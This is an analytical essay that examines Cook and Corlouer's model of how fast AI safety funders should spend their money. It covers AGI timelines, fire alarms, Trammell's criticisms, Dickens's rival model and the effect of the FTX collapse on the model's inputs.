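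The recommendation also depends on how well research can replace influence. If it can do so perfectly, nearly all the money goes to research, which decays more slowly and has less steeply diminishing returns. If research can barely replace influence, the funder has to spend heavily to build up influence, because it starts with much less influence than research.

### Betting on long or short timelines

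Someone who expects AGI by 2030 might still save, because they think nothing done before 2030 will help much and money could make a real difference if AGI comes later. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines. The model favours it only occasionally, when the chance of success is very low now but would rise steeply after an amount of preparation achievable within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much. In their example, the chance of success in 2022 is 0.1%, the discount rate is 0.5%, and research can easily replace influence. Reaching a 50% chance of success would then take about 69 more units of preparation, which is not achievable by 2030 but might be by 2050.

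Conversely, spending heavily now can be justified even if AGI probably won't come until 2050. A very high discount rate justifies it trivially. A more interesting case is when research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either decays quickly or soon becomes expensive. Cook and Corlouer's example of this case has medium difficulty and a substitution exponent ρ of about zero.

The default inputs meet most of these conditions, since influence decays quickly and its price rises steeply. Only ρ, at 0.3, is higher than in the example. People who think influence is strictly necessary would set ρ at zero or below, and they should probably spend faster than recommended in the nine scenarios.

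A funder who plans around the wrong timelines can do much worse in the model. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) compared two sets of timelines, one with a median of 2027 and one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. A funder who moves from near certainty in the Metaculus timelines to near certainty in the shorter ones, and changes the spending schedule accordingly, gains about 40% in the model's score. The reverse change gains about 20%. Elsewhere in the post, he finds that people who are very confident in short timelines have the most to gain from better forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures. He was less confident in these results than in the earlier ones.

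Moving less than ten percentage points of belief from one set of timelines to the other gains little or nothing. Cook also argued that pushing for more spending made sense under either set, because funders were spending much less than was optimal even under the medium timelines.

### Allowing for uncertainty about everything

Each of the nine scenarios assumes that the funder knows the growth rate of capital, the shape of the success curve and the other inputs exactly. In late November 2022, after a conversation with David Field and a comment from Vasco Grilo, Cook published an extension that drops this assumption. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the same equations many times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. Investment returns also vary, so the fund can shrink. Cook looked for simple rules that do well on average across the draws, rather than the perfect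 schedule for each one.

Among rules that spend the same share of capital every year, half on research and half on influence, the best spent 4% to 6%. Among rules that spend one share each year until 2030 and another afterwards, the best spent about 8% and then about 6%. Cook called the results preliminary because he had used few samples.

He took them as further evidence that funders were spending too little. They do support that, but the difference is small. The 4% that represented business as usual in the earlier comparison is now within the best range. On a $4,000m fund, going from 3% to 5% means spending an extra $80m a year, while going from 3% to 35% would mean an extra $1,280m. Even the 8% for the years before 2030 is lower than the recommended rate in seven of the nine scenarios. The rates are probably this low partly because a funder who doesn't know when AGI will come has to keep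 money in case it comes late.

The simulation also let the funder spend money after a fire alarm, and Cook thought the best rates would be higher without that option. In the original model, a fire alarm had the opposite effect and raised early spending, so a funder can't simply adjust the 4% to 6% upwards to correct for the option.

### The second model

Cook and Corlouer say that two distinct models support their main finding. Cook designed and solved the second one, the alternate model, on his own. It replaces money with capacity, K, a stock of everything that grows, including skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge as well as money. The funder can use up capacity at a rate x to produce direct work, C, such as adding safety features to current AI systems or calling in favours from developers and policymakers. Cook calls this crunching. The equations are

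K′ = r × K − x

C′ = c × x^η − 0.5 × C

Capacity grows by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. Direct work loses half its value in about 1.4 years. The exponent η is 0.3, and c again represents competition but never falls below 0.5. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of the direct work done. Cook guessed that using half of all capacity in one year would give a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived that year.

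If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses very little capacity for crunching, up to about 3% a year, compared with 5% to 10% if the median is 2030. In every case, the heaviest crunching begins only after the most likely year for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explain that waiting is better as long as capacity grows faster than the probability of AGI falls, after allowing for the discount rate.

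Preparing mainly for the years after 2027 is reasonable, even though the most likely single year for AGI to arrive is around then. The log-normal curve has a long tail, so its peak comes well before its median. With a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2060, the chance that it arrives after 2027 is about 87%.

The assumption that a movement's people, skills and money can grow by 20% a year indefinitely is harder to defend, and the late crunch follows largely from it. Capacity always grows by at least 20% a year, while the yearly probability of AGI never falls by more than about 14%, 6% and 4% a year, respectively, on the three timelines used here. By Cook and Corlouer's explanation, waiting is therefore better until the funder has done enough direct work to reach the flat top of the success curve or the period ends.

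The alternate model gives the main finding little support. Its rates are shares of capacity used up on direct work, while the 3% estimate of actual spending is a share of money spent on anything. Training researchers, for example, counts as spending in the main model but can count as investment in capacity in the alternate one. To show that funders were using up too little capacity on direct work, Cook and Corlouer would need an estimate of how much funders were using up in 2022, and the post doesn't give one. Even if the two kinds of rate were comparable, the alternate model's recommended rates for the 2040 and 2050 timelines would be about the same as actual spending, and it would recommend an increase only for the 2030 timelines.

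## Faults, disputed assumptions and inputs that have changed

Soon after the post appeared, Philip Trammell, who had made the case for patient philanthropy, published several pages of comments on it. He thought a model of roughly this kind was "largely on the right track" for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget, as long as that person's choices don't affect how AI developers and other outsiders behave. But he found mistakes "large enough to render the quantitative conclusions unreliable".

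### One funder or several

A funder who controls only part of the budget has to guess what other funders will do and how they will respond. That makes the problem a game, and adding realistic detail soon makes a game too hard to solve. Trammell's own work treats the timing of spending as a simple game, and he said this was part of the reason his conclusions differ.

Suppose that funders together hold $1,000m and that the best joint spending rate is 10%, or $100m this year. One of them holds $100m, and the others spend 3% of their $900m, which is $27m. To bring the total to $100m, the small funder would have to give $73m, or 73% of its money. If the others spent 12%, or $108m, the small funder should give nothing this year. So a single funder can't simply adopt the 5% to 35% that Cook and Corlouer recommend for all funders together.

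In later notes on patient philanthropy, Cook describes a small donor who thinks the large funders spend too fast. The large funders would pay for the same projects now anyway, so the small donor's money makes little difference until those funders run out of money. But if the small donor shares the large funders' values and beliefs, and they spend at the best rate, the small donor has no reason to wait. Cook also suggests a trade between patient and impatient donors. For some years, the patient donor gives to projects that the impatient one chooses, and afterwards the impatient donor gives or invests as the patient one prefers.

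Cook thought Trammell's point about games was fair. He had started the project to study a narrower problem, how to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, and that field had more or less one large funder. Existential risk fits the assumption of a single funder less well. Cook still thought the assumption was good enough, because the funders share a goal and because he doubted that AI companies neglect safety in response to the funders' work. But funders who share a goal can disagree about timelines. At medium difficulty, a funder who expects AGI around 2030 would want the group to spend 30% a year, and one who expects it around 2050 would want 10%.

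### The unit of money

Trammell's other main criticism concerns the fire alarm. For research after the alarm, Cook lowered the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05 so that money would achieve less, but whether it does depends on the unit of money. One unit raised to any power is still one. Above one unit, a smaller exponent gives less output, and below one unit it gives more. For spending of $100m a year:

| Unit of money | Spending in that unit | Output at 0.3 | Output at 0.05 | Effect of the change |
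|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | 100 | 3.98 | 1.26 | × 0.32 |
| $1,000m | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | × 1.78 |

After the alarm, $100m becomes a third as productive if the program measures money in millions of dollars, but nearly twice as productive if it measures money in billions.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm. He added that the program measures money in millions and starts with thousands of these units, so a smaller exponent at least has the effect he intended. He expected a future version to keep the original exponent and multiply the output by a constant. This would solve the problem because changing the unit would then affect spending before and after the alarm equally. He later wrote that he had not computed results with a corrected version.

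His reply clears the nine scenarios of this fault, but not the tests of diminishing returns, which also change exponents. At $100m a year, raising the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.45 doubles output as well as making returns diminish less steeply, so those tests can't show which of the two changes raised the spending rate. The Monte Carlo extension has the same problem if it draws its exponents at random without adjusting for the effect on output.

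### Is a warning a reason to save?

Cook and Corlouer ran the model with two kinds of fire alarm. If funders can spend 10% of their money over six months, the score is 36% higher than with no alarm. If they can spend 20% over a year, it is 56% higher. In both runs the alarm also raises spending in the early years, which Cook and Corlouer hadn't expected.

This conflicts with Cook's expectation that, in the Monte Carlo runs, the option to spend after an alarm would lower the best spending rates. He also told Trammell that if there will be many good opportunities after an alarm, the early spending recommended in the main results is probably too high.

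The two sets of runs treat money after the alarm differently, which probably explains the conflict. In the Monte Carlo runs, money has the same returns after the alarm as before it. In the earlier runs, the research exponent drops to 0.05 after the alarm, so the amount of money hardly matters. By a rough calculation from the default inputs, a funder who still has $4,000m when the alarm sounds and spends 10% of it over six months, half on research, adds about 1.8 units of research. A funder who has saved almost nothing and can spend only $1m a year on research adds about 1.3 units, nearly three quarters as much.

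Most of the benefit of an alarm of this kind doesn't depend on savings. The alarm raises preparedness and brings the steep part of the success curve closer, much as a larger endowment would. Cook and Corlouer tentatively suggest a similar explanation. Research during the alarm also goes faster if more research already exists, which is another reason to spend early.

With the exponent at 0.3, a funder who has saved almost nothing gets only a sixth as much research after the alarm as one with $4,000m, so saving is worthwhile. Cook's proposed correction, which keeps the exponent at 0.3, would probably shrink the rise in early spending and might reverse it.

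### Whether funders could spend that fast

One forum commenter found it attractive that lowering the bar for grants could raise the movement's lifetime impact by up to 35%, but lowering it that far also seemed a terrible idea, so the commenter concluded that something in the model had to be wrong. When another reader asked what, the commenter said that much faster spending might do harm, for example by giving effective altruists a reputation for being "ridiculously profligate", and that funders might already have paid for every project that looked worthwhile.

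The equations rule out both possibilities, because in them more spending always produces more research and influence. Spending 35% of $4,000m means $1,400m a year, about 12 times what funders would spend at 3%. With an exponent of 0.3, this produces about 2.1 times as much new research in the first year, even if nobody has proposed enough projects to use the money. Spending 5% means 1.7 times as much money as at 3%, and produces 1.2 times as much new research. So the commenter's objection to spending 35% is serious, but it is much weaker against spending 5%.

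Cook and Corlouer partly agree, saying that funders lack people to vet grants and lack good projects that could absorb much more money. Grantmakers can start new projects, though, so returns might diminish less steeply later. This favours raising spending gradually, but it doesn't clearly favour saving. A field that can't absorb $1,400m this year may also be unable to absorb several years' savings just before AGI, unless someone has first paid to enlarge it.

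### Research by other people

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines, is that it leaves out research by universities and companies. All research in the model comes from the funder's own spending.

A user of the model can approximate outside research in two ways, but Cook and Corlouer think both are poor. One is to let the stock of research grow by itself, but it then grows exponentially and soon becomes enormous. The other is to raise the discount rate to account for the chance that someone else solves the problem. This increases early spending but treats the outsiders' success as a complete surprise. They suggest adding a separate term for outside research.

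Cook and Corlouer also argue that the model can ignore outsiders if they do little, and that the funder's schedule doesn't matter if they do a lot. The second claim is too strong, because outsiders may do little by 2030 even if they do a lot by 2045.

In the medium difficulty case, the 50% mark is 22 units of preparedness away, and one more unit adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of success. If outsiders supply 22 units by 2040, one more unit would then add 2.5 points, which is a reason to save. If they supply 66 units by then, one more would add only about 0.1 points. The funder's work would matter mostly if AGI came before the outsiders had finished, so the funder should spend now. Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model relies on the same reasoning. Anyone who agrees with his colleagues that AI safety will receive far more work if AI comes later should probably spend faster than the nine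 scenarios suggest.

The model ignores the possibility that funders could delay AGI, for instance by supporting laws that slow its development. Cook and Corlouer think this matters little if AGI is close, but they are less sure about longer timelines.

### Money left over after AGI

In the main model, money left over when AGI arrives is worth nothing. Dickens made the opposite assumption in his 2021 model and got much lower spending rates. In that model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, safety succeeds if the research done by the time AGI arrives exceeds an unknown threshold. If it does, the funder's reward is the logarithm of the remaining money. If it doesn't, everyone dies and the reward is zero.

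| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | 3% a year at its peak |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

With a median of ten years, Dickens gets 5%, while Cook and Corlouer get 25% to 35% with a median of eight. Much of the difference probably comes from how they value leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave it no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. In that version, the best choice was to spend far more each decade, and sometimes everything at once. He changed it because he thought it made the question trivial, since a funder with only one thing to buy will obviously spend a lot on it.

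A reader objected that if friendly AGI makes the future astronomically good, a philanthropist's remaining money hardly adds to it, so the philanthropist should maximise the chance of friendly AGI. Dickens answered that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He preferred the new version because shorter timelines still justified faster spending in it, which strengthened that conclusion.

The reader's objection is convincing for money that a funder has already set aside for AI risk, which is the case Cook and Corlouer's model is meant for. Dickens's version is closer to the real decision for a funder with one budget for all causes. Dickens also told a commenter that, despite his model's low rates, he thought it more likely than not that funders concerned with the long-term future were spending too slowly. He expected them to speed up as they found more projects and as their wealth became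 easier to sell.

### The capital that disappeared

FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the post appeared. Without Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, the method that gave $4,000m for AI risk gives about $1,900m. Cook and Corlouer had already tested different amounts of starting capital:

| Share of the $4,000m | Score | Compared with the full amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.031 | 10% |
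| 10% | 0.092 | 29% |
| 50% | 0.219 | 69% |
| 100% | 0.317 | 100% |
| 150% | 0.386 | 122% |
| 1,000% | 0.668 | 211% |

Halving the money lowers the score by 31%, while switching from a constant 4% a year to the best schedule raises it by 14.9% in the medium 2040 case. Even a funder with almost no money gets a small score, because past research and influence still exist and the chance of success was never zero.

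In the model, a smaller fund should also spend a smaller share of its money, because it has to save before it can reach the steep part of the success curve.

The collapse of FTX also undermines the assumed growth rate of 20%. Excluding Bankman-Fried's money, the movement's funds grew from $10 billion in 2015 to $15.3 billion in 2022, or about 6% a year. In the model, slower growth lowers the recommended spending rate, but the recommendation is still above the actual 2022 rate.

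The estimate of actual spending was unreliable even before FTX collapsed. Cook and Corlouer got a rate of at most 3% by putting Open Philanthropy's capital at $17,800m, a figure for 2021. For the model's starting capital, they used the October 2022 estimate of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth, $8,200m. If a sixth of that smaller sum was for AI, the $80m that Open Philanthropy spent on AI in 2021 was 5.9% of its AI capital, not 2.6%. Money that Moskovitz had already moved into his foundation might explain part of the gap between the two figures. Still, $80m is also 4.2% of the $1,900m left after FTX collapsed, which is within the 4% to 6% range that did best in the Monte Carlo runs. On these figures, the case that funders were spending too little depends on short timelines.

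The discount rate should probably be lower too, which would mean less early spending. A synthesis of forecasts on Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 18%, or about 0.25% a year. Cook meant the rate to cover smaller disasters and unknown dangers too, but these would have to be several times as likely as a global catastrophe to justify his 2% rate.

### Shorter timelines and new donors

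After Trammell's comments, Cook hoped to write a follow-up that assumed less money and shorter timelines, two changes with opposite effects on the model's results. When he wrote the post, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, with a quarter of the probability before 2030 and a quarter after 2072. Giving equal weight to the two sets of timelines that Cook compared in December 2022 produces a median of 2030, but still a one in four chance that AGI would come after 2041.

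Even a funder whose forecast hasn't changed since 2022 now faces a higher yearly chance of AGI, because the years to which the model's curve gave almost no probability are over. Suppose AGI has not arrived by the start of 2027. On the short timeline, the chance of AGI within a year is then about 12% and the median moves to 2032, five years away instead of eight. On the medium timeline, the yearly chance is about 4%. Both chances stay roughly steady for the next several years, so the formula for the case solved by hand applies fairly well. With 10% growth and Cook's 2% discount rate, it gives spending of about 16% a year on the short timeline and 5% on the medium one. If a user restarts the program in 2027, the new curve will start at zero again and leave out most of this risk.

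Cook also says that his own view depends most on timelines. If he thought AGI more likely than not to arrive after 2100, he would almost certainly want funders to spend less now. He lists other beliefs that favour saving, including that opportunities are poor today, that there will be great ones just before AGI, and that the large funders' capital may not be secure. Doubts about that capital are a reason for other donors to save, because their money may be needed if a large fund disappears, but a reason for the owner of an insecure fortune to spend sooner or diversify.

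New donors, including people who own shares in AI companies, are a reason for existing funders to spend faster. If new donors double the yearly research budget, each extra dollar adds only 62% as much as before, so a dollar saved for those years is worth less. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady inflow of new money to the model and doubted that it would change the recommendations much, but these experiments were preliminary.

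If rising share prices double a fund's value while its grants stay the same, its spending rate halves, but under the model a richer funder should spend a larger share.

### Saving to buy AI researchers

MacAskill's argument for saving money to hire AI researchers conflicts with Cook's defaults, under which money buys little research after the alarm. Cook and Corlouer suggest that a user who expects highly capable AI tools before then should keep the fire alarm and set high returns on spending after it.

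A rough example shows how much of the savings a funder must be able to spend after the alarm for saving to be better than spending now. Suppose that by the time of the alarm, investments and the yearly research budget have both grown tenfold, and each dollar buys ten times as much research labour. With the exponent still at 0.3, an extra dollar spent then adds only 0.4 times as much research as an extra dollar spent today, because the budget is already so large. But a dollar saved today has become ten, so saving it produces four times as much research as spending it now if the funder can spend all ten in time. At Cook's default, the funder can spend only 10% of the money, and saving produces only 0.4 times as much. To break even, the funder would have to be able to spend a quarter of the savings, or more after allowing for the chance that AGI comes without a clear warning.

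The case for saving would be stronger if AI labour also made returns diminish less steeply, for example because thousands of AI researchers could work in parallel without getting in each other's way. Cheaper labour alone has a limited effect, because at an exponent of 0.3 a tenfold fall in its price only doubles the research a given budget produces.

Some early work also can't be replaced by later work. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* points out that funders would lose something by putting off all work aimed at long timelines, and that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. Cook guesses that money probably won't be useful after AGI, and he favours more aggressive giving now.
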